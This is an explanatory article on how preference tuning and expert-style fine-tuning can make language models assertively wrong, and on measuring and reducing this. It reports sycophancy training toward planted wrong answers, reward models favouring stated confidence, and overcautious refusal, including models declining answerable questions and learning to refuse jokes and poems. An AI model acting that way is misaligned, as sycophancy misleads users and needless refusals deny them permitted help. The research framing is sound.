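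A study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* used more than 3.4 million prompts to test how 20 models, including some trained for medicine, handled false medical claims. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge letters into which doctors had inserted a false recommendation, such as a daily glass of cold milk to soothe the oesophagus. Others contained health myths from Reddit. Professional clinical language and appeals to a senior clinician's authority were especially likely to mislead the models, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*.

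*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) calls this effect "clinical language shielding" and argues that it also affects human readers, who take medical wording as a sign of credibility. But comparing letters with Reddit posts doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A discharge letter surrounds the false claim with true, relevant details about a patient, and a model has good reason to trust hospital records more than social media. The models also weren't scoring answers, so the study is only indirect evidence of how they would behave as judges.

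*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is marked as better. The researchers compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score.

Preferring high confidence scores is reasonable for the better answer in a pair, because a model should be confident when it is right. But the reward models also preferred high scores on the worse answers, where they should have preferred low ones. The text was otherwise identical, so the stated confidence must explain the difference. The test expressed confidence through numbers rather than tone, so it doesn't establish that reward models also favour a physician's phrasing, though the crowd workers' preference for assertive text makes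 this plausible.

### From reward to probability

A small bias in the reward can cause a large change in the model. Preference tuning usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before tuning, π(y) its probability afterwards and r(y) its reward. Training then tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

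The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the total. This is only possible if r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer, which gives

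π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to the earlier probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question about metformin and kidney disease. The first is hedged and correct: the drug may be unsafe when kidney function is poor, so check the label. The second is assertive and wrong: metformin is contraindicated at an eGFR below 45. Before tuning, the model gives the hedged answer a probability of 0.6 and the assertive one 0.4. The reward model scores the assertive answer 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. The bonus multiplies the weight of the assertive answer by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.39:

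0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6) ≈ 0.83

The wrong answer is now the model's most likely output, with a higher probability than the right one ever had. Any reward advantage above about 0.04 would have put it ahead. The wrong answer's final probability depends heavily on β, and would be about 0.50 with β at 0.5 and about 0.97 with β at 0.05.

These figures can result from only a slight preference among judges. In the usual reward model, judges choose an answer with an advantage of 0.2 only about 55% of the time, yet tuning on that preference can produce a model that gives the wrong answer 83% of the time. This happens because, with the penalty term, tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power here.

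A preference for assertive answers doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose instead that a model is right 60% of the time and uses assertive wording half the time, whether it is right or wrong. The same bonus then raises assertive wording from 50% to about 88% of answers. Accuracy stays at 60% because the bonus applies equally to right and wrong assertive answers, but assertively worded errors rise from 20% to about 35% of all answers.

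Accuracy falls only if assertive answers are wrong more often than hedged ones. This is likely when a model doesn't know an exact fact, as in the metformin example, because the vague answer is safe and the precise one is a guess. If judges noticed the mistake often enough to cut the wrong answer's reward by 0.3, that answer would have a net disadvantage of 0.1, and its probability would fall to about 0.20. Mistakes in specialist answers are hard to notice because most judges can recognise an expert tone immediately but can't check the kidney limit without looking it up.

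The formula also applies to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. Solving the formula for r gives the reward as β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a constant, so the tuned model and its starting model together define a reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* could therefore include models tuned this way in its tests of reward models.

There is less evidence that human ratings have made models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned on a large number of human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested at the same rated quality. They call this result preliminary. The models also differed in pretraining and other training data, so human feedback may not be the reason.

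### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when no one judges its style. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. On AIME24, a set of competition problems that the model attempted eight times each, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost equally confident in nearly every answer.

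Expected calibration error can fall during such training only because the model gets more answers right, so the researchers also used a version that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. By this measure, overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the overconfidence was there before training, and the increase was measured in one model on one mathematics test.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the increase. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there is no penalty for concentrating probability, a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. They state that every optimal solution has this form, but their proof shows only that one does. A model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns just as much. Rewarding only correctness therefore allows a model's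 answers to collapse to one but doesn't require it.

A model can justifiably be almost certain of its answer to a training problem that it now solves every time. On a new problem, however, it may be almost certain of an answer that was right for a similar problem but is wrong for this one. This can happen because a model's probabilities tend to change gradually as the wording of a question changes, even though changing one number can completely change the correct answer.

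The researchers also prove that improving accuracy can conflict with improving calibration during training. Correct answers usually come with higher confidence, so a training step that makes them more likely also tends to raise average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, this works against calibration. Rewards designed for calibration therefore have to improve it without reducing accuracy.

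One might expect rewarding confident wording directly to do more damage. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users even when they are wrong. Each training question included a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 point for contradicting it and earned 0.2 points for hedging. It could also earn up to 0.5 points for using words that express certainty.

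The sycophancy training hardly changed calibration, although the paper's title suggests a collapse. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A control model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers had an error of 0.099. Accuracy was also similar, at 55.6% before training and 54.9% afterwards.

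The training may have been too short to have much effect. Sahoo used a β of 0.1, and agreeing earned 2 points more than contradicting. Training all the way to the end point that the formula describes would multiply the odds of agreeing rather than contradicting by e²⁰, or about 485 million. But the training lasted only 750 steps, and Sahoo reports that the model initially resisted the planted answers, correcting two of the three in a small check before training.

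The test also measured the probabilities of the answer letters on ordinary exam questions. A model that had learned to write "certainly" more often could sound much more confident without any change in these probabilities. Sahoo's result is therefore weak evidence about stated confidence, the kind that readers and raters respond to.

Correcting the reward model's bias doesn't reliably make a language model's stated confidence more accurate. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* introduced two methods for correcting the bias, and Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested both on trivia questions in *Rewarding Doubt*. The error in stated confidence was 0.33 with one method and 0.36 with the other, compared with 0.35 for Llama 3 8B with no such training.

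## How to measure the change without being misled

Readers and model judges tend to favour answers that sound expert, so a developer can't rely on their impressions to determine whether fine-tuning has made a model less accurate. A reliable test needs questions with checkable answers and several comparisons, each ruling out a different mistake. The table lists the comparisons in the order a developer would set them up.

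| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compare the specialist model with its own starting model | Specialist training caused a gap that really comes from model size, age or pretraining |
| Fine-tune a second copy on the same answers in a neutral tone | The expert style caused a loss that any fine-tuning on these answers would cause |
| Find the best prompt for each model separately | One model knows more, when the prompt merely suits it better |
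| Retest questions the starting model answered correctly | The model forgot nothing, when new correct answers have replaced old ones |
| Add new questions from the field | Training taught the model nothing, or memorized training answers count as knowledge |
| Ask for open-ended answers as well as multiple choice | A model that can recognize a fact will also write it correctly |
| Measure calibration as well as accuracy | Two equally accurate models are equally safe to rely on |

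Training the neutral-tone copy is probably the hardest part to get right, and much of the dispute over warm models is about which control to use. Ideally, both sets of training answers state the same facts at about the same length, and both copies train for the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

Prompts can affect the measurement because fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a question format without changing what it knows. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in models with extra pretraining on code. Such a model might answer a question about the US president and then continue into computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

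Even with good prompts, small differences need a statistical test. In Jeong and colleagues' evaluation, LLaVA-Med, which reads medical images, scored higher than its starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant in only 12.5% of all comparisons.

### Counting the questions on which two models disagree

In Keng and Sun's test of spotting medical jargon, the general model scored 58.8% on 2,990 questions and the medical model scored 53.1%. The general model got 368 questions right that the medical model got wrong, and the reverse was true for 197. On the other 2,425, both were right or both were wrong, so those questions can't show which model is better.

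McNemar's test uses only the 565 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any disagreement, so the expected number of wins for each would be 282.5, with a standard deviation of √565 / 2, or about 11.9. The general model won 368, which is 7.2 standard deviations above that. If the models were equally good, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than one in a billion.

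You can't calculate this result from the two overall scores, because the same scores can come from different numbers of disagreements. Suppose the test had only 299 questions and the general model led by 17. If it won the disagreements by 37 to 20, the chance of a split that uneven would be about 3%. If it won them by 82 to 65, the lead would be the same, but the chance would be about 19%, so the lead could easily be luck.

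McNemar's test measures net change, so it can miss forgetting when the model also learns about as much as it forgets. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, fine-tuned nine versions of Qwen2.5-7B for teaching computer science in Chinese. On 1,359 multiple-choice questions, the starting model scored 70.86% and one of the fine-tuned versions scored 70.79%. That version got 50 questions wrong that the starting model had answered correctly, but it also got 49 right that the starting model had missed. Because these changes nearly cancel out, McNemar's test finds no difference (p = 1).

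Some of those 50 earlier answers were probably lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues propose a correction that assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a) / (k − 1) of all questions. The share that should turn from right to wrong by luck alone is

F = (1 − a before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a after)

For Zhang and Fan's two models, F is 0.2914 / 3 × 0.2921, or about 0.028. That is 39 questions, which leaves only 11 of the 50 losses to explain. But the formula also assumes that the model guesses afresh after training, and a fine-tuned copy probably repeats many of its starting model's guesses. The real loss is therefore probably between 11 and 50 questions.

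Luck also affects a test that includes only questions the starting model got right. Because of how the questions were chosen, the starting model scores 100%, so almost any change to the model will look like forgetting. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing each fact with several prompts, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and by giving the neutral-tone copy the same questions.

Testing the specialist model on new questions in its field shows what it gained, provided the questions don't overlap with its training data. Zhang and Fan found such an overlap in their own project. They had written training examples to correct a model's mistakes on a 176-question test, and three of the examples repeated test questions word for word.

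### Why exam scores and similarity scores can mislead

A specialist model can keep its scores on standard knowledge tests and still become less reliable in use, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did. One reason is that multiple-choice questions limit the answers a model can give. Suppose that, for metformin's kidney-function limit, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to 45 and 0.3 to the correct figure, 30. If the options are 15, 30, 60 and 90, the model picks 30 and gets the mark. If a patient asks it to explain the limit, its most likely answer is 45.

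Standard exams also rarely give credit for declining to answer, so they can't detect a habit of guessing. Many of their questions cover well-documented facts, which models are less likely to forget.

Scores for similarity to expert text mostly measure style, because they count the characters, words or phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Changing 30 to 45 in the diabetes clinic's answer alters two of nearly 400 characters, so the dangerous version would get an almost perfect score. The plain version would score much lower, even though all four of its facts are correct.

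In Zhang and Fan's project, similarity to textbook answers rose from 0.29 for the starting model to 0.51 for the version they deployed, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. The version with the highest similarity score on questions about the model's weak points was the least accurate, at 67.1%.

Using a language model as a judge didn't reveal the problem either. The judge compared open-ended answers from the version in use with those from a retrained version that was 2.9 points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, and it chose each version 61 times. Zhang and Fan attribute the tie to the small number of prompts. A test with 144 prompts can reliably detect only a preference of about 63% to 37% or stronger, and they calculate that detecting a 55% to 45% preference would take 983 prompts. The tie may also be accurate, since two models can write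 equally good explanations and still differ in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Calibration improved even though accuracy fell. The version in use had a calibration error of 0.155, compared with 0.242 for the starting model. A developer who measured only calibration or only accuracy would have missed the change in the other.

### Refusals, length and the number of claims

Suppose one model answers 100 prompts, and evidence supports half the claims in each answer. Its average score is 50. A second model refuses 60 of the prompts and is no more accurate on the other 40. If a refusal counts as fully supported because it contains no false claims, the second model's average is

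(60 × 100 + 40 × 50) / 100 = 80

The second model would score 20 if refusals counted as zero and 50 if they were left out. To avoid misleading readers, researchers need to report both that the model answered 40% of the prompts and that evidence supported 50% of the claims in those answers.

The method in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) deletes doubtful claims from an answer, and an answer with nothing left counts as fully supported. At the strictest setting reported, 97.20% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions counted as fully supported, but only 10.80% still contained any text. Of the answers that still contained text, 78.48% were fully supported.

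Hedged answers are harder to classify. *MARO* (2026) tested question-answering systems on Korean policy reports. One system refused all ten questions that had no answer in the reports, but it also refused 18 of the 90 that did. Another refused none of the ten outright and mostly hedged. How careful the second system seems depends on whether hedges count as refusals or answers.

Refusals hardly affected the paragraphs in Abu Ahmad and colleagues' study, because every model made at least one checkable claim on at least 2,494 of the 2,500 prompts. Length could matter more. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct facts in model-written biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If every 100 words contain 20 claims, the short biography has about 19 correct claims and one error, while the long one has about 90 correct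 claims and nine or ten errors.

A specialist model could seem less accurate than its starting model merely because it writes more. Asking both models for the same length helps only if their answers come out at that length. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked for 200 words, the models' average lengths ranged from 112 to 264 words.

Scores that reward more claims can distort the comparison in the other direction. The web-search check in the same study uses the same formula as its citation check, with a target of 19 supported claims. A paragraph with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 0.62, while one with 30 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 0.73. Scoring only the share of supported claims would give 0.90 and 0.60, reversing the ranking.

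### How the evidence source changes the score

Abu Ahmad and colleagues checked claims against source articles and against web search results, and the two checks had a correlation of only 0.22. A true claim may be missing from the source article, and a web search can return poor sources. For the arts and humanities, Facebook supplied evidence more often than any other website.

Afzal and colleagues compared several automatic checks with ratings by people with a medical background. The first check used only Wikipedia. The others used a source document first, then Wikipedia for claims the document didn't support. Of these, one used a large language model, another used a smaller model that tests whether one text follows logically from another, and the last accepted a claim only if both models did. The table gives average scores out of 100.

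| Text | Wikipedia only | Large model | Logic model | Both models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 55 | 97 | 85 | 83 | 84 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 53 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| Answers from supplied extracts | 38 | 100 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| Answers from memory | 71 | 88 | 32 | 31 | 63 |

When both models had to agree, the scores were close to human ratings for summaries but only half the human score for answers from memory. A check that works on summaries may therefore fail on answers from memory, which matter most for factual forgetting. Even if a check's average score matches the human average, it may not be finding the right errors, because two checks can reject the same number of claims but disagree about which ones are false.

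### How well automatic checks agree with people

Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested the checks in their benchmark, SciFactCheck, on 958 claims by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. Two annotators in each of the five subject areas, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the field, decided whether each claim was worth checking scientifically. If it was, they judged whether the reference material supported it. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

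κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The annotators agreed on 72% of their judgments about support, which gave a κ of 0.30. That implies chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement. Their κ on whether a claim was worth checking was 0.29. They disagreed, for example, about the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings, with no comparison given. On support, κ was 0.57 in the life sciences but only 0.06 in the arts and humanities.

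The web-search check agreed with the annotators on 69% of claims (κ = 0.27), and the source-article check agreed on 61% (κ = 0.05), barely better than chance. This comparison favored the web-search check because the annotators mainly relied on the same search results. But the web-search check covered only three of the seven pairs of scientific and starting models, so the evidence of a fall in supported claims for the other four comes entirely from the source-article check.

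Random mistakes by a checker would mostly add noise to the comparison between two models, and 2,500 paragraphs per model can compensate for a lot of noise. A bias against one model's style would not average out. Suppose 80% of each model's claims are true, and a checker rejects every false claim. If it accepts 80% of true claims in plain wording but only 75% in specialist wording, the plain model scores 64% and the specialist-sounding model scores 60%. That gap is about as large as the one between the general and scientific groups, even though the two models in this example are equally accurate. To detect such a bias, experts would have to check a sample from each model without knowing which model wrote it.

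The citation check was more dependable, agreeing with a manual check on 90% of 115 references. But it tests only whether a publication exists, and 10 of the 35 real publications were unrelated to the topic.

In medicine, automatic checkers can miss most of the errors that clinicians find. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, had GPT-5.4 check answers about mental health and prenatal care against a collection of 30.3 million medical passages. GPT-5.4 refuted only 25.6% of the errors clinicians had marked. When the researchers also counted claims with missing or conflicting evidence as errors, the share caught rose to 55.8%, but more than half of the flagged claims were false alarms.

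The same system caught 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims that experts wrote from research articles. Claims in ordinary medical answers are harder to match to evidence. An answer may give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams while the relevant passage gives it per kilogram of body weight. GPT-5.4 didn't find a larger share of the errors when it reasoned more. Huang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the approach, but tests of six models can't establish that, and newer models may do better.

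AI judges can also err in the other direction. In *NewsBench* (2026), which covers news reports, an AI judge tended to reject claims that experts considered valid, although the experts agreed only moderately with each other.

Checkers do much better when they already have the right document. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged whether a cited reference supported a medical claim. On 200 pairs of claims and references, its verdicts agreed well with the majority view of three senior medical experts (κ = 0.79). Developers could therefore require a specialist model to cite a source for each claim, but this would test how well the model uses sources rather than what it can recall without them.

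## Choosing training answers the model can support

If a specialist model has lost accuracy, its developer can revise the training answers to keep the expert's vocabulary, order of argument and tone but remove claims the starting model has not learned. Training is then less likely to teach the model to guess. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and compared four versions of it. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and 3,468 questions from Open Assistant, a public collection with answers written by volunteers.

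### Four ways to find what a model knows

The simplest method is to have the model write its own training answers, since it is less likely to use facts it never learned. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this for factual questions and kept human answers for other prompts, such as story requests. In a preliminary experiment, Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with and without a search tool. Evidence supported 55.4% of the claims in the biographies written with the tool and 39.1% in the others. But when a copy of the model was trained on the biographies written with the tool, only 35.7% of its claims were supported, compared with 37.9% for a copy trained on the unaided ones. Preference tuning made this gap much wider. The share of supported claims fell to 23.5% when the model learned to prefer the biographies written with the tool, and reached 41.6% when it learned to prefer the more accurate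 of its own.

A model's own answers also contain errors, and FLAME trains on those errors too. Evidence Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues introduced, adds a fact check. GPT-4o-mini splits the model's answer into claims, compares each with Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the claims that Wikipedia supports.

The other two methods start from the human answer and remove parts of it. UNITcut is based on a filter by Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. For each token t in a claim, the filter looks at the tokens the model considers most likely. Let S be the total probability of those that keep the meaning and C the total for those that contradict it. Then

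uncertainty of the claim = 1 − Πₜ Sₜ / (Sₜ + Cₜ)

Suppose a model is given the clinic answer up to "an eGFR below" and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "30", 0.1 to "thirty" and 0.4 to other figures. The two forms of 30 have a combined probability of 0.5, out of 0.9 for all figures, so the ratio is 0.56. If the claim's other words add no uncertainty, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.56, or 0.44. Wu and colleagues removed the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training set. If half the claims in a specialist training set were new to the model, removing a fixed quarter would leave many of them in place.

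Recall Rewrite, the fourth method, questions the model about each claim.

### Recall Rewrite on one specialist answer

The metformin answer from the diabetes clinic illustrates the steps, though both the answer and the results below are invented. Recall Rewrite uses the recall test described earlier, in which the starting model answers five questions per claim, twice each. A second model (GPT-5-mini in the study) splits the metformin answer into claims, writes questions that don't reveal the claims, and judges the starting model's replies.

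A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a correct answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. Each question gets two answers, which may differ, so one question can add to both totals.

| Claim | Questions with a correct answer | Questions with a contradictory answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin is contraindicated at an eGFR below 30 | 2 | 4 | Unknown |
| The label calls for a kidney test at least once a year | 4 | 2 | Known |
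| Long-term use can lower vitamin B12 | 5 | 0 | Known |
| B12 deficiency can damage nerves | 5 | 0 | Known |

For the kidney limit, the model's pairs of answers were 30 and 45, 45 and 45, 60 and 60, 30 and 30, and 45 and 60. It sometimes finds the right figure but doesn't reliably know it. The second model therefore deletes that claim and changes as little else as possible:

> As a physician who manages diabetes every day, I would approach this systematically. First, renal function: the label calls for a test at least once a year. Second, haematological and neurological sequelae: long-term use can lower vitamin B12, and B12 deficiency can damage nerves. I therefore recommend periodic surveillance of both.

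The new answer sounds like the same physician, but its most important warning is gone. Recall Rewrite doesn't weigh claims by importance, and many of the claims it removes are true. In one real training answer, it deleted the true statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because all ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

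The questions can also give a wrong measure of what the model knows. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but three named the wrong city, and the claim was removed even though a separate claim about Warsaw had passed. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradictory answers and failed because too few answers stated the whole claim.

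If too little remains to answer the question, the second model replaces the answer with a refusal. It did so for 302 of the training questions, sometimes without good reason. In 114 of those cases, it had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that depended on knowledge. More than half of those 114 answers were computer code.

### Accuracy and its price

Becker and colleagues tested the trained models on biographies of 500 people and on paragraphs about 500 other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The percentages below leave out refusals, which would otherwise inflate them.

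| Training answers | Supported claims, biographies | Number of supported claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | 73.0% |
| UNITcut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable answers, but the model declined to write half the biographies and made about half as many supported claims. The percentages imply that false claims fell further, from about 9,000 to 2,000.

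Much of the improvement came from choosing which people to write about. In biographies of the 248 people both models covered, about 49% of the ordinary model's claims were true, compared with 56% of the Recall Rewrite model's. Better answers therefore account for roughly 8 points of the 20-point rise, and refusals for the rest.

Most of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people it declined to write about, less than 40% of what the ordinary model wrote was true. The ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision, for example. The other test produced fewer refusals (55), but eight were on subjects that the ordinary model got mostly right. One was Lovenox, a brand of the anti-clotting drug enoxaparin. The ordinary model made 21 claims about it, all correct.

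UNITcut may be the better choice when coverage matters, because it raised the share of supported claims by 9 points while losing almost no supported claims. When Becker and colleagues cut the number of refusals in the Recall Rewrite training set from 302 to 100, the model declined to write only 66 biographies, and the share of supported claims in the biographies fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's. On the other subjects, Recall Rewrite kept a small lead over UNITcut, with 82.8% of its claims supported.

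FLAME failed here, but in Lin and colleagues' original tests it raised Llama 2 70B's score on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. A model with 4 billion parameters makes more mistakes when it writes its own training answers, which may explain the difference.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods change the length of the answers and the number of refusals as well as the share of known claims. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues made three training sets from the same questions, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied the share of knowledge-dependent claims that were known.

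| Known claims in training answers | Supported claims, biographies | Number of supported claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 | 79.0% |

This is good evidence that unknown claims in the training answers cause errors, although the answers also got shorter, from 16.5 claims each in the first set to 12.6 in the last. Raising the proportion of known claims from none to half had almost no effect on the share of supported claims. The benefit appeared somewhere between half and all, but the experiment can't show where. A developer who removes only some of the unknown claims may therefore gain little.

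All three sets contained the same number of refusals, but only the first taught the model to decline often. This is probably because refusals in the first set separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The other sets also contained confident answers full of facts the model lacked, so their refusals would have followed no clear pattern. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they spread "I don't know" evenly over familiar and unfamiliar questions.

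Recall Rewrite also worked on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, though the gain was smaller. The share of claims that were supported rose from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on the other subjects. But refusals to write a biography rose from 3 to 120, and the number of supported claims in biographies fell by 30%.

Qwen's general ability fell only slightly, from an average of 69.8 to 68.9 on four tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions. The largest drop, 3.2 points, was in following instructions, entirely because of refusals. The model declined 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing such as jokes and poems. Its training set had included refusals to tell a joke and to draw a cat in text characters, from which it apparently learned to decline creative work.

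The whole procedure cost about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees, or 1.3 cents per training answer. At that rate, 100,000 answers would cost about $1,300, not counting the computing needed to run the starting model. Becker and colleagues see the many steps as an obstacle to using the method on large training sets, but a company with a few thousand expert answers could easily afford it.

### Teaching a model to say that it does not know

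Developers can also keep the training answers to questions the model knows and train it to decline the rest. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the two stages of R-Tuning, the best-known method, as finding the questions the model gets wrong and then fine-tuning it to answer them with a phrase such as "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with refusals used much the same method and also lost some correct answers.

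The loss can be severe. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on general questions from Google searches, then tested it on biomedical questions.

| Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| R-Tuning | 27.9% | 65.6% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed rewards | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% |
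| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% |

R-Tuning removed most of the wrong answers but also half of the correct ones. On a multiple-choice test of school science, the model declined 88% of the questions after R-Tuning, although the same model had scored 82% with only a prompt.

The fixed-reward method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues show that this can lead to what they call an abstention trap. Suppose the model tries a hard question eight times, gets it wrong seven times and declines once. The average reward is −0.875, so the GRPO formula described earlier gives declining an advantage of about 2.65. Groups of attempts like this are common early in training, and they push the model to decline before it has had a chance to find correct answers. Once it declines every time, all the rewards are equal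 and it stops learning.

KARL bases the reward for declining on the model's other attempts at the same question. If any of them is correct, the model could have answered, so declining scores the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, declining earns a full point. In an initial stage, KARL also trains on part of the data with a reward for correct answers and nothing for wrong answers or declining, so that groups of attempts without a correct answer don't push the model to decline. This gives a much better balance, though the share of correct answers is still 8 points lower than with training on correctness alone.

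Even a model that often declines to answer may decline the wrong questions. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), R-Tuning gave a Gemma model an abstention precision of only 56.7%, so more than four in ten refusals were mistaken. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that refusal training works poorly on errors that draw on real knowledge of the subject, where models declined only 33% of the time. A wrong kidney-function limit for metformin is probably such an error, because the model has learned a good deal about the drug.

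A model's habit of admitting ignorance can also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to admit ignorance. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. Becker and colleagues' model declined without such an instruction, so this failure isn't inevitable.

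Medical models often need to refuse dangerous requests as well as questions they don't know the answer to, and training for these two kinds of refusal can interfere. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced correct answers, but teaching them in the reverse order did not.

A less drastic option is to keep the full answer and add a warning. Wu and colleagues trained models to end each answer with a list of the claims they were unsure about. This didn't measurably reduce the answers' helpfulness or accuracy, but the lists were little or no better than chance at identifying false claims, with a balanced accuracy between 50% and 55% (chance is 50%).

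*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), which is unrelated to the persona method of the same name, also keeps the training text. It marks poorly supported statements in the text and penalizes the model for being too confident in those words. It improved factual scores, but the trivia tests supplied the model with relevant documents, so the gains on those tests are weak evidence of better recall from memory.

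### Professional data and facts that the model lacks

No published study appears to have tested knowledge-aligned fine-tuning on answers by physicians, lawyers or other professionals. Becker and colleagues list specialized fields among the settings that still need testing. The biomedical results for KARL come from a model trained on general questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested medical questions but used prompting instead of fine-tuning. When Qwen3-14B was given the option to decline, it declined 22% of the questions and its accuracy fell from 48% to 37%. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have got nearly half of the declined questions right, about the same share as in the test overall, so it seems to have declined almost at random.

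The closest work on professional training data, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), rewrites answers to make them safer. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of 100,000 medical answers as relatively safe, then revised 45,000, partly to remove overconfident diagnoses. Rewriting medical answers on this scale is evidently practical. But the revisions did not take into account what the model being trained knew, so the stronger model may well have added correct facts that a smaller one lacks.

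Professional answers probably contain more unknown facts than Open Assistant's, which would make them a harder test. Recall Rewrite would then remove more of each answer and produce more refusals, and it would probably remove exact doses and citations first. Training only on known facts could also make a model overconfident, as Wang and colleagues found, but Becker and colleagues did not measure calibration.

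Sometimes the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach a model facts it lacks, such as a hospital's protocols or the details of a software company's new product. If the hospital removed all such facts from the training answers, the model would learn the right style but not the protocols. But according to *SEAT* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on new facts can cause a model that used to correctly answer "I don't know" to make up answers about unrelated things it was never trained on.

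Becker and colleagues recommend adding knowledge through continued pretraining or a search tool, because a model needs to see a new fact many times to learn it reliably and fine-tuning sets are comparatively small. The hospital could train the model to sound like its physicians, using answers the model can support, and supply the protocols as documents when someone asks a question.

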